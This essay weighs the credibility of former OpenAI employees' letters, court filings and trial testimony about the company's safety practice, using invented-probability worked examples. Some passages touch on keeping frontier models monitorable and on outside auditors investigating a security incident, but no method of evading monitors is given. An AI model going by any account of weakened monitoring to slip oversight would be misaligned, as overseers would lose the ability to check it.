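Former employees can put the same claim to the public or a court in several ways, and the legal protections against a false claim differ:

| Form | Example | What it adds | What is still missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open letter | Right to Warn | A public statement, with names if the signers choose | An oath, and any duty to answer questions |
| Amicus brief | The twelve former employees | Names, and a lawyer responsible to the court for the filing | An oath, and questions from the other side |
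| Declaration | Markov | A penalty for perjury, and often supporting documents | Questions from the other side |
| Deposition | Mira Murati, Tasha McCauley | Questions under oath from lawyers, who can confront the witness with documents | A jury in the room |
| Live testimony | Rosie Campbell | Cross-examination in front of the judge and jury | Anything the lawyers choose not to ask about |

An oath discourages lies but not honest mistakes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a former employee would publicly accuse a company of skipping a safety review with a probability of 60% if it had skipped the review and 20% if it hadn't, and that half of the 20% comes from lies and half from honest mistakes. An accusation in an open letter then has a likelihood ratio of 3, which raises a reader's estimate of the probability that the company skipped the review from 25% to 50%. If the threat of perjury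 prevents nine lies in ten, the probability of a false accusation falls to 11% and the ratio rises to about 5.5, which raises the reader's estimate from 25% to 65%. Preventing the remaining lies would raise the ratio only to 6, because the honest mistakes would remain.

Cross-examination can also catch mistakes, because a lawyer can ask how the witness knows. If it exposes half of the mistakes, only 6% of the false cases still produce an accusation that survives the questioning. The ratio is then 10, and the reader's final probability is 77%.

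These gains depend on lawyers asking the right questions. Witnesses answer questions from lawyers who want to win a case, while the signers of a letter choose what to write about. In *Musk v. OpenAI*, whether OpenAI's tests were good enough mattered only as far as it helped show that the company had abandoned its mission or that Altman was dishonest.

### Murati, McCauley and the safety board

The case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) found no "smoking-gun document" in the first two weeks, and Gonzalez Rogers said that the trial depended on "who the jurors are going to believe".

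On 6 May the jurors watched a recorded deposition by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. According to The Verge's account, relayed by Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, Murati said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviewed models before release. When asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no".

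This account is better evidence about safety practice than anything in the open letters of 2024, because it identifies the speaker, the listener, the safeguard at stake and the department that could contradict the story. Murati heard Altman's statement herself, but she was less well placed to know what the lawyers had told him. Her claim that the statement was false is therefore partly an inference, though as an OpenAI executive she could have asked the lawyers.

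Murati now runs Thinking Machines, an OpenAI competitor, which might give her a reason to harm Altman, but she didn't testify as if she wanted to do him as much damage as possible. According to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), she also said she had wanted him to stay as chief executive in 2023 because OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". She had signed the staff letter demanding his return, even though she believed he was sometimes deceptive.

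McCauley, who sat on OpenAI's board from 2018 to 2023, gave a similar account in her video deposition. According to *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, a Business Insider article reposted by SarkariForms, she said Altman had wrongly claimed that GPT-4 Turbo had legal clearance to skip the safety board before a launch in India. This version may conflate two incidents, since the unreviewed test in India took place in 2022 with an early version of GPT-4, and GPT-4 Turbo came out a year later. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported, without mentioning India, that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, accused Altman of releasing GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review.

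Murati and McCauley were probably both describing what Altman said about GPT-4 Turbo, so their accounts should probably be counted as one incident. McCauley may have learned of it from Murati or another executive. A reporter's summary of a sworn statement is also less precise than the statement itself.

McCauley could speak with more authority about the board. She said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", and that they depended on him for the information they needed to oversee the company. Shivon Zilis, another former director, said the board had "voiced extreme concern" that ChatGPT had been released without any communication with it. Zilis works for another of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so jurors had good reason to discount her testimony. McCauley had no such ties to Musk, but she had voted to dismiss Altman and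 lost her seat over it.

### Campbell under cross-examination

Rosie Campbell, one of the brief's twelve signers, testified in person on 7 May. She had worked on OpenAI's AGI readiness team, which studied how to prepare for very powerful AI. She told the jury that OpenAI had become more focused on products during her time there and had closed both of its long-term safety teams, hers and the superalignment team. About half of her team left the company rather than take other jobs there.

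Campbell also told the jury about Microsoft's unreviewed test of GPT-4 in India, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. She did not think the model was a huge risk, but she said OpenAI needed to "set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful".

Microsoft had already confirmed in 2024 that the approval was missing, so her testimony adds little evidence that the lapse happened. It is more useful for judging how much the lapse mattered. Although she is a critic of OpenAI and was called by Musk's side, she said under oath that the immediate danger was small, which readers of Kokotajlo's original account could not have known.

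OpenAI's lawyers did not get her to withdraw any of this, as far as the press reports show. They tried to limit what the jury would conclude from it:

- They asked about money and computing power. Campbell agreed that building AGI probably required a lot of funding, but said that the computing power for commercial products was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission".
- They asked her to compare OpenAI with Musk's own company. She said that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's.
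- Jurors also heard that she had signed the November 2023 letter asking for Altman's return. She explained that she had feared OpenAI would fall apart and its staff would end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety.

The answer about xAI hurt Musk by making him look like a poor champion of AI safety. It isn't evidence that OpenAI's own practice was adequate, since a company can be better than xAI and still skip reviews. Her explanation of the 2023 letter is more useful to an outsider. She is only one of 747 signers, but under oath she gave a reason for signing that had nothing to do with trusting Altman on safety.

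Some of the other witnesses said little about what happened inside OpenAI. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified for Musk that a nonprofit's board should not tolerate a chief executive who releases a model without the required safety review. Schizer assumed that Molo would prove the facts, so his opinion was not evidence that Altman had done this. Musk's side had paid him between $300,000 and $375,000, at $1,500 an hour. Stuart Russell, who had signed Not For Private Gain, warned about the race to build AGI. eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* objected that Musk's lawyers still had to connect such warnings to specific decisions at OpenAI. Critics had said much the same about the Right to Warn letter.

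Musk's lawyers challenged OpenAI's witnesses in turn. Joshua Achiam acknowledged that his stake in the company was worth more than $10 million, according to The American Bazaar (2026). Musk's lawyer Molo began cross-examining Altman by asking whether he was completely trustworthy, and Altman replied, "I believe so," according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

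### A verdict about timing

*Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reported that the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and that Gonzalez Rogers then dismissed the case. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that Musk planned to appeal.

To reach that verdict, the jurors had to decide when the time limit ran out. They did not have to decide whether Altman had misled Murati about the safety board, or whether OpenAI had closed its safety teams for good reasons. The jury sided with Altman, as headlines reported, because Musk had missed a deadline, and that is not evidence for or against OpenAI's testing. A verdict for Musk would not have settled much about testing either, because his claims concerned OpenAI's charitable purpose and its deal with Microsoft.

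### What someone who left in 2024 can say about 2025

When the twelve filed their brief, none of them could describe OpenAI's current practice from experience, because Hilton had left in 2023 and the last of the others in 2024. OpenAI published a new version of its main safety policy four days after the filing. In February 2026 it hired a new head of preparedness, Dylan Scandinaro, from Anthropic. Campbell, who testified in May, could not have seen how preparedness work was going under Scandinaro. Former staff often hear from friends who are still at a company, but that information is second-hand.

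A simple model shows how quickly this sort of evidence can fade. Suppose a witness convinces a reader that a company's safety practice was poor in early 2024, with a probability of 80%. Suppose also that each year there is a 30% chance that the company has changed its practice so much that the testimony no longer applies, in which case the reader goes back to 25%. The probability that practice is poor is then:

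| Years since the witness left | Chance that the old practice continues | Probability that practice is poor now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 80% |
| 1 | 70% | 64% |
| 2 | 49% | 52% |
| 3 | 34% | 44% |

The 30% is a guess, and the right figure depends on the claim. An account of what Altman told the staff in 2020 doesn't go out of date. Claims about his honesty should also go out of date slowly, because he still runs the company. A description of how a particular team tested models could be out of date within months, especially if OpenAI has since closed the team.

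Courts make the problem worse because they are slow. Campbell's sworn account of the India test came about three and a half years after the event, and almost two years after Kokotajlo had told a newspaper about it. By contrast, Korbak and colleagues published their open letter in the same autumn that OpenAI dismissed them. An outsider who wants to know what a company is doing this year will usually have to rely on evidence that no lawyer has tested.

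### Not For Private Gain and the restructuring

Twelve days after the brief, ten former OpenAI employees joined lawyers, economists and campaigners in signing Not For Private Gain, an open letter that was another attempt to stop the restructuring. Five of them (Adler, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Krueger and Sastry) had also signed the brief, so 17 different former employees signed at least one of the two documents. Goldman (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, counted nine former employees, apparently leaving out Page Hedley, who worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018.

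The outside signers included the Nobel-winning economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz and several professors of corporate law. They were better qualified than most AI researchers to judge whether a charity may give up control of its main asset, but they had not watched OpenAI test a model. Listing them with former staff can make all the signers seem to have both kinds of knowledge.

Most of the letter's evidence comes from OpenAI's own legal documents, announcements and public statements, cited in footnotes. That makes it easier to check than the brief's account of staff meetings, but a well-read outsider could have compiled nearly all of it. The signers also listed 13 groups of questions for the attorneys general to ask, including which alternatives the board had considered and what part investors had played. Former employees evidently didn't know the answers. Sending the questions to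 the attorneys general was more useful than putting them to the public, because attorneys general supervise charities and can investigate them.

OpenAI's reply again mentioned that some of "these former employees" worked at Anthropic. The letter's organisers pointed out that none of its signers from OpenAI worked there.

OpenAI changed its plan on 5 May 2025, announcing that the nonprofit would keep control of the business. The group called this a possible "step in the right direction" in a follow-up letter (Not For Private Gain (2025)) but asked for details. OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October, after the two attorneys general had obtained 20 concessions in return for not objecting. The group compared the result with the original plan in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025):

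| Question | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the mission come before profit? | No | Yes for safety and security decisions, otherwise no |
| Does the nonprofit control the company? | No | It can block safety and security decisions, and it appoints the company's directors |
| Does the promise to stop competing and assist survive? | Not by default | Yes, with the rest of the Charter, but not in the company's certificate of incorporation |
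| Does the nonprofit govern AGI? | No | No |
| What is the nonprofit's share worth? | About $30 billion, by press reports | About $130 billion, or 26% |

The group still thought the restructuring went against OpenAI's mission, but called the outcome a "substantial improvement" on the original proposal. The concessions don't show that the former employees' factual claims were true, because the attorneys general could have wanted the same safeguards at a company with an excellent record.

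The twelve signers' forecast is also hard to evaluate because it described what would happen if shareholders took control from the nonprofit, and OpenAI did not carry out that plan in full. If the company cuts corners on safety under the new structure, the signers will have been right about the danger but not necessarily about its cause. If it doesn't, that wouldn't necessarily prove them wrong, because the safeguards they campaigned for may be the reason.

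The most important of those safeguards for internal safety practice is the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee, which can stop a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The group questioned how this would work, mainly because all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board, and because part-time directors would need their own staff and experts to oversee a company with thousands of employees. A September 2024 document apparently described the committee's existing powers, but OpenAI had not published it when the group wrote its statement.

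## What signing cost and what the signers stood to gain

OpenAI responded to both April 2025 documents by mentioning that some former employees worked at Anthropic, which implied that they had something to gain by criticising OpenAI. People who defend such letters often argue that the signers must mean what they wrote because they risked money or careers. Both arguments are about motive, which matters more for some claims than for others.

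### How a cost makes a signature informative

A costly signal is an act that is informative because a person who did not believe its message would be unlikely to make the sacrifice it requires. The economist Michael Spence set out the logic in 1973, using education as his example. In his model, employers can't see how able applicants are, and a degree doesn't improve their ability. Employers can still use degrees to pick out able applicants if less able students find a degree so much harder to earn that they don't try. A degree that was equally hard for everyone to earn would not separate the two groups.

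Someone who believes an open letter's message may give up a good deal to sign it. A doubter might sign to please colleagues or look principled, but probably wouldn't sacrifice much for that. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the most believers would give up to sign is spread evenly between $0 and $100,000, and the most doubters would give up is spread evenly between $0 and $20,000. If signing costs $10,000, 90% of believers and 50% of doubters sign, so a signature has a likelihood ratio of 1.8 as evidence that the signer believes the message.

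Most readers care less about the signer's sincerity than about the company. Suppose that 60% of staff would believe a critical message if the company's practice were poor, and that 20% would believe it, mistakenly, if practice were sound. The table shows what a reader learns when an employee picked at random turns out to have signed:

| Cost of signing | Believers who sign | Doubters who sign | Ratio for "the signer believes it" | Ratio for "practice is poor" |
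| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 100% | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| $10,000 | 90% | 50% | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| $15,000 | 85% | 25% | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| $19,000 | 81% | 5% | 16 | 2.5 |
| $20,000 | 80% | 0% | No limit | 3 |
| $60,000 | 40% | 0% | No limit | 3 |

The last column does not rise above 3 because a cost keeps out insincere signers but not mistaken ones. Raising the cost from $20,000 to $60,000 deters half of the believers who would have signed, and readers learn no more from each signature. So even a very large sacrifice, which can be overwhelming evidence that the signer is sincere, may be only moderate evidence about the company.

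### What the Right to Warn signers risked

The largest documented sacrifice is Daniel Kokotajlo's. When he left OpenAI in April 2024, he refused to sign the exit agreement that would have forbidden him to criticise the company. He told Roose of the *New York Times* that his vested equity was worth roughly $1.7 million, the vast majority of his net worth, and that he was prepared to lose all of it. The share of his wealth matters more than the sum, because Joshua Achiam, whose stake in OpenAI was worth more than $10 million by 2026, could have lost the same amount and kept most of his money.

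OpenAI promised a month later not to cancel anyone's vested equity, so Kokotajlo may never have lost his. His refusal still shows that he was sincere, because he expected to lose the equity when he made that choice. Someone with no serious worries about OpenAI would have had little reason to risk $1.7 million for the right to criticise it. The refusal doesn't show that his worries were correct.

Jacob Hilton, who left OpenAI in 2023, did sign his agreement, by his own account only to keep his equity. He criticised the company publicly after it released him from the agreement. He is an example of the bottom row of the table, someone who believed the criticism but stayed quiet because he stood to lose a lot of money by speaking.

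Kokotajlo risked his vested equity in April by refusing the agreement, but not everyone who signed Right to Warn made that sacrifice. By the time the 13 signers published the letter in June, OpenAI had withdrawn the threat to vested equity, though some former staff may not have trusted the promise. Shares in a private company are also hard to sell without its cooperation, so a critic could still worry about missing the next sale.

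Signers also risked their careers more generally. The four OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously, which reduced their risk of losing their jobs. Former staff risked losing future work with OpenAI and its partners. But signing evidently didn't put off every employer, since William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler were both working at Anthropic two years later. It may have done little harm to the career of a researcher who wanted to work on AI safety outside OpenAI.

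### Cheap signatures

Signing Pacing the Frontier carried little professional risk at OpenAI and Anthropic, because both companies endorsed it. Axios reported that Sam Altman had said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", so OpenAI employees who signed were publicly agreeing with him. Korbak and colleagues counted 394 OpenAI employees who eventually signed, up from 330 on the first day. Some added stronger comments. Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that governments afraid of falling behind might tolerate catastrophic risks. But his comment was about governments, and OpenAI had no obvious reason to object to it.

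Signing was probably riskier at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg was attacking this kind of warning on the same day. A Meta employee's signature is therefore somewhat better evidence of conviction than an Anthropic employee's, although Meta's chief scientist made signing somewhat safer for his colleagues by signing too. The 37 people who backed SB 1047 while working for companies that opposed it also took some risk.

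In November 2023, OpenAI's staff had a share sale to rescue, so in terms of the table the cost of signing was below zero.

Someone who risked little by signing can still be sincere, but readers need other evidence of that, such as a record of saying the same thing when it was unpopular.

### When an interest matters

A claim is weaker evidence when the signer has an interest in making it, because the signer is then more likely to make it even if it is false. Suppose a neutral employee would accuse a company of skipping a test with a probability of 60% if it had and 10% if it hadn't. The likelihood ratio is 6, so a reader who thought there was a 25% chance that the company skipped the test would raise that to 67% after hearing the accusation. Now suppose someone with a strong reason to harm the company would make the accusation with a probability of 80% if it were true and 40% if it were false.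 The ratio falls to 2, so the accusation is still evidence, but it raises the reader's estimate only to 40%.

Once someone can check a claim independently, its credibility no longer depends on the signer's motives. Microsoft confirmed the main points of Kokotajlo's story about the India test, so readers can believe those points even if he wanted to hurt OpenAI. But his motives could still have affected which facts he chose to report. A hostile witness may truthfully describe one skipped review and leave out forty that went ahead, so confirming one incident doesn't show that it was typical.

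OpenAI tends to point out the interest signers have when they work for a rival. Anthropic has hired many of OpenAI's safety staff. *The AI lab revolving door spins ever faster* (Brandom, 2026) gives the recent example of Andrea Vallone, one of OpenAI's senior safety research leads. AI companies commonly pay staff partly in shares, so a former OpenAI researcher at Anthropic may gain if customers or recruits lose confidence in OpenAI.

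Critics may also join a competitor because of their criticism. Someone who decides that OpenAI is careless may look for work at Anthropic, which presents itself as the careful alternative. Researchers also move from Anthropic to OpenAI, as Korbak and OpenAI's current head of preparedness did. Ignoring everyone with a tie to a competitor would exclude many of the people who know how these companies work.

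A signer's interests can make some parts of a document less reliable than others. Todor Markov already worked at Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, when he wrote his sworn declaration, so his low opinion of Altman's character deserves much less weight than a neutral witness's would. His account of the staff meeting needs less discounting because many colleagues could contradict it, and the exit documents need none.

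Shares can also give a signer a reason to stay quiet. A former employee who still holds OpenAI equity loses money if criticism damages the company, and may have stood to gain from the restructuring that the April 2025 signers opposed. Criticism from such a person is more credible than criticism from someone with no stake, but outsiders usually can't tell which former employees still hold shares.

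The effect of belonging to a close circle is harder to assess. Many of the signers are friends or former colleagues who share a worry about catastrophic risk. Their approval offsets some of what a signer loses, and a doubter may sign to avoid disappointing them. Members of the group may also interpret an ambiguous event in the same way. If a manager cuts a test from two weeks to one, they might all see it as reckless, while an outsider might think the manager was just busy.

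Some signers want a policy, such as SB 1047 or an international agreement on pacing. This is a reason to be careful with their estimates of the risk, but it doesn't affect whether the policy is a good idea, which readers can judge from the arguments.

OpenAI also had a great deal at stake in October 2026. It would lose staff, customers and political support if people thought it punished researchers for caring about safety, so its denials need the same scrutiny as its critics' accusations.

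### The letter by three dismissed researchers

OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety, in the week of 28 September 2026. The *Wall Street Journal* broke the news on 1 October (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). OpenAI said at the time that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". A week later they published a four-page letter to the company's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council.

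Korbak and colleagues wrote that they had kept to the "working norms of the time", and each of them gave a separate account.

Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR during an investigation into a serious security incident. In a post that Huo quoted, he said OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He said that OpenAI's head of safety told him in a meeting that the company no longer trusted him, and that a guard then took his badge and walked him out. In the letter, the three added that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the investigation while it was under way, and that Korbak had tried to follow the policies in place at the time.

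Balesni had also worked on the investigation and was trying to get several AI companies to agree on commitments to keep their models monitorable. He said that on his exit call, OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property. He denied sharing any. According to the letter, he had discussed the work with board members and top executives, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

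Wang said that OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. By her account, she had permission to use the inbox for recruiting and asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but it did not. The executive's messages appeared alongside her own, and she opened a sensitive one by accident. She told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access.

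The three also denied leaking information for a 1 September article in The Information about supposed new model designs that would be harder to monitor. They said the article had undermined their own work. They had heard a rumour about a shared board-level memo, but wrote that OpenAI had never raised it with them.

They ended with three recommendations:

1. OpenAI should keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors in the company, and should not use the firings as a pretext for backing out. Altman had promised on 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees.
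2. It should keep its most advanced models monitorable. As long as safety depends on monitoring, neither OpenAI nor its competitors should go ahead with developments that make it harder.
3. It should publicly reaffirm that staff may raise concerns inside and outside the company, and set out clearly how they may work with outside safety organisations.

OpenAI replied on 9 October that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) reported that the investigation had uncovered "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the three had disclosed. OpenAI denied ever firing anyone for raising concerns, praised the three for "their willingness to speak up and challenge ideas",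 and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. Huo reported that OpenAI also claimed the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the violations were not limited to their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo that OpenAI gave Huo, a research leader "strongly" agreed with the three recommendations.

### What neither side has disclosed

In those replies, OpenAI did not name the policies, describe the information or identify anyone who had received it. Press reports fill some of the gaps but differ on what the information was. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, cited a Bloomberg report that some of it concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) described suspected leaks of model designs to an outside expert.

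Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, added that OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Greenblatt was then a researcher at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that took part in the same investigation as METR. People who leak secrets have a reason to use disappearing messages, but so does anyone who worries about hackers. If 90% of leakers and 60% of other safety researchers use them, the likelihood ratio is only 1.5. The setting may also have deleted the best evidence, in which case neither side can publish it.

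The three, for their part, did not list the materials Balesni shared or the people he shared them with, and did not describe the email Wang opened. They may have had no choice, since a fuller defence could itself break their confidentiality agreements.

| Claim | Who supports it | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI fired three named safety staff in the same week | Both sides | Established |
| Two of them had worked on the incident investigation | The three; OpenAI has not disputed it | Safe to accept |
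| Balesni shared work materials outside OpenAI | The three | Safe to accept, because it doesn't help them |
| The shared information was confidential | OpenAI; the three deny it | One side's word against the other's |
| Wang opened a sensitive email in an executive's inbox | Wang | Safe to accept, though only she says it was an accident |
| OpenAI's policies were clear | OpenAI; the three say the rules for the investigation were still changing | One side's word against the other's |
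| OpenAI fired them for putting safety first | Balesni | His inference about other people's motives |

OpenAI denies retaliating and the three deny leaking, but these general denials are almost no evidence, because both sides would make them whether or not they were true.

Wang's account is stronger evidence because OpenAI could check nearly every step of it. The company should have her requests to the IT department, the access records and her message to the executive. She would have taken a big risk by inventing these in a letter to the people who oversee safety there. OpenAI has not publicly contradicted her on any of them. Companies often avoid discussing former employees, so suppose there is a 95% chance that OpenAI would stay silent if her account were true and a 60% chance if it were false. Its silence would then be about 1.6 times as likely if her account is true.

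Balesni invited OpenAI to send its specific concerns to the three, and predicted that it wouldn't because, he said, the stated reasons were a pretext. The invitation is weaker evidence of innocence than it looks, since he asked for a private message. A guilty person would have risked more by inviting OpenAI to publish the evidence.

OpenAI's claim that its policies were clear fits poorly with its agreement that it should set out clearly how staff may work with outsiders. It may have agreed only to be polite. Publishing the policy that applied in August would largely settle whether it was clear.

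Both sides may also be describing the same conduct. A researcher who sends details of an incident to an outside evaluator might be putting safety first and breaking a confidentiality rule at once. If so, the main questions are what he sent and whether anyone had authorised it. Well-run companies also fire people for leaks, and OpenAI had a recent reason to be strict. Free Press Journal noted that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room.

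The law does not settle whether OpenAI treated the three well. In a post that Nolan quotes, Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, explained that California protects whistleblowers who go to the government or raise concerns inside their company, but not those who go to private organisations or the press. OpenAI could therefore have acted lawfully and still discouraged its staff from working with the people best able to check its models.

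According to Constantin, twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman on 29 October to ask what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was a firing offence. They asked for answers by 13 November. Those facts would help most, and OpenAI is in the best position to supply them.

### The reverse of a mass petition

Pacing the Frontier had many signers, who agreed on a few general sentences and mostly had no personal dispute with their employers. The October letter has nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Its three named signers described their own jobs and dismissals in detail, but their employer disputes their conclusion, and they have an obvious interest in the outcome because they want to clear their names.

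A letter from three people can't show that an opinion is common, but it is better evidence about particular events. The signers' personal stake is a good reason to doubt Balesni's theory about why OpenAI fired them, but it matters much less in judging whether Wang asked IT to remove her access to an inbox.

The three signers are not independent witnesses to OpenAI's motives, because they share a grievance and had started a position paper on monitorability together before they joined the company. If the correlation between their judgements is 0.5, the formula for the effective number of signers gives 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.5), or 1.5 independent witnesses. Their accounts of events are more independent, because each describes a separate conversation with OpenAI.

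Their backgrounds could also be expected to make them favour outside auditors, as their first recommendation does. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, and Wang led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute, which does similar work. Their motives for making the recommendation matter little, however, because OpenAI agreed with it.

The loss of their jobs is not a costly signal, though it may have been a heavy loss. A loss is a costly signal only if someone accepts it in order to act, and nothing in the letter suggests that the three expected OpenAI to fire them. OpenAI had already fired them when they wrote, so their jobs were no longer at risk, but they still took a risk by giving details that the company could contradict.

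The letter's evidence about internal safety practice mainly concerns whether staff can work with outsiders and raise objections. It shows that three people close to the company's safety work thought their conduct was normal and lost their jobs over that conduct or something related to it. Either the rules were unclear or the three misjudged them badly. The letter contains little about how well OpenAI tests its models.

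### Fear and the number of future letters

Wang wrote that the message to OpenAI's staff was "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next". She and her colleagues have a stake in this claim too, but the dismissals could frighten staff even if OpenAI had excellent reasons for them, because that fear depends on what staff believe happened. OpenAI has told the public very little about what happened.

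In April 2024, OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks (The Decoder, *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*). The dismissals didn't prevent a critical letter, Right to Warn, from appearing less than two months later, but all the current OpenAI employees who signed it did so anonymously.

If fear does reduce the number of letters, outsiders could easily mistake the silence for progress. The first row of this table repeats the earlier invented example, in which a reader starts at 25% that a company regularly skips required tests. Fear could change the figures in more than one way:

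| Situation | Letter if practice is poor | Letter if practice is sound | Probability of poor practice after a letter | After a year without one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No unusual fear | 60% | 20% | 50% | 14% |
| Fear halves the number of letters everywhere | 30% | 10% | 50% | 21% |
| Fear prevents letters only where practice is poor | 15% | 20% | 20% | 26% |

In the middle row, letters become half as common although no company has improved, and a year without letters is much less reassuring than before. In the bottom row, companies that skip tests also punish critics, so a letter is a good sign, because staff still dare to write at the careful companies. Real companies are unlikely to be that extreme, but the bottom row shows that ranking companies by how many of their employees complain can mislead.

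Fear also makes signing harder, so the people who sign anyway are more likely to mean it. As in the table of costs, this improves the evidence only up to a point. Once doubters have stopped signing, more fear only keeps sincere critics from signing.

After the dismissals, staff may write just as many letters but put fewer facts in them. Korbak and Balesni had both signed Pacing the Frontier, but neither claims that OpenAI fired him for it. Both say their private contacts with outside researchers got them into trouble. A cautious OpenAI employee might conclude that it is safe to sign a broad petition but dangerous to discuss a particular test with an evaluator.

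If staff criticism declines, an outsider can look for signs of whether the cause is fear or better practice. If practice has improved, criticism should eventually decline among both current and former staff. If staff are afraid, current employees should go quiet or withhold their names while former employees keep describing problems, including recent ones. Former employees' knowledge goes out of date, so this comparison works best for people who left within the past year or so. OpenAI could reduce the fear by publishing its rules on contact with outsiders, because staff who don't know what is allowed have a reason to avoid even permitted contact.

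## How the claims compare with what later came out

Readers can now compare the letters with laws, company policies and outside investigations that came later. But a later source supports a letter only if it doesn't rely on accounts from the same people, and in such a small industry it may often rely on them.

### When a later report counts as corroboration

The likelihood ratios of a letter and a later report multiply, with one adjustment:

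combined ratio = ratio for the letter × ratio for the report, given the letter

If the reporter found people who learned the facts separately, the second ratio is about as high as it would be without the letter. If the reporter talked only to signers, the ratio is close to 1, because people who believe a claim enough to sign it will usually repeat it to a reporter, even if they are mistaken.

Anonymity makes these cases hard to tell apart. In July 2024, a month after Right to Warn, unnamed whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission about OpenAI's contracts. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, they wrote that the agreements could penalise staff who took concerns to federal regulators. This looks like confirmation of what the letter's signers had claimed, but some of them may have been behind the complaint. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a separate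 group would have complained with a probability of 40% if the claim were true and 10% if it were false, and that the signers would have complained with a probability of 80% in either case. For a reader who was at 50% after the letter:

| Who could have complained | Ratio for the complaint | Probability that the claim is true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A separate group | 4 | 80% |
| The letter's signers | 1 | 50% |
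| Either, with equal probability | 1.3 | 57% |

In this example, the complaint loses most of its value as evidence because we don't know who made it. The contracts are better evidence because their wording is the same whoever hands them over.

A fact should be judged by its original source rather than by who repeats it. Not For Private Gain (2026), a September update from the group that fought OpenAI's restructuring, quotes trial testimony by Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Kolter said the committee had formally asked to delay a model's release twice, and that its requests for more data had delayed other releases. The group had questioned whether the committee could oversee the company, so it had no reason to invent evidence that the committee could. But Kolter has a reason to present his committee as effective, and the group noted that it lacked details of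 when and why the delays happened.

People with different motives may still rely on the same information. Korbak and colleagues wrote that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, and quoted Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as calling the trend negative. Pachocki had little reason to exaggerate a weakness in his own company's models. But Korbak had investigated the problem for OpenAI, so Pachocki may have learned about it partly from Korbak's work.

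### The claims and their outcomes

In this table, "overtaken" means that a claim was true when the signers made it but no longer is.

| Claim | Made by | Outcome | Independent evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Companies have only weak duties to share risk information | Right to Warn | Overtaken in part | California's SB 53 |
| Contracts stop staff from voicing concerns | Right to Warn | Confirmed for OpenAI, then overtaken in part | OpenAI's exit documents |
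| Whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity | Right to Warn | Confirmed for most US states, contradicted for New York | State laws |
| Critics have reason to fear retaliation | Right to Warn | Untested | None; OpenAI gives other reasons for the disputed dismissals |
| Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without approval | Kokotajlo, a signer | Confirmed | Microsoft |
| Hundreds of engineers could have stolen GPT-4 | Saunders, a signer | Untested | None |
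| OpenAI broke its promise of computing power for superalignment | Not For Private Gain | Probably confirmed | Unnamed staff, who may overlap with earlier press sources |
| Shareholders in control might cut corners on safety | Former employees' brief | Untested | None; OpenAI changed its plan |
| Companies may be close to automating AI research | Pacing the Frontier | Supported in part | METR's report on Anthropic |
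| OpenAI might end its work with METR | October 2026 letter | Contradicted | OpenAI's November agreements |
| OpenAI might give auditors much less access | October 2026 letter | Confirmed against its promise, contradicted against past practice | The auditors' own terms |

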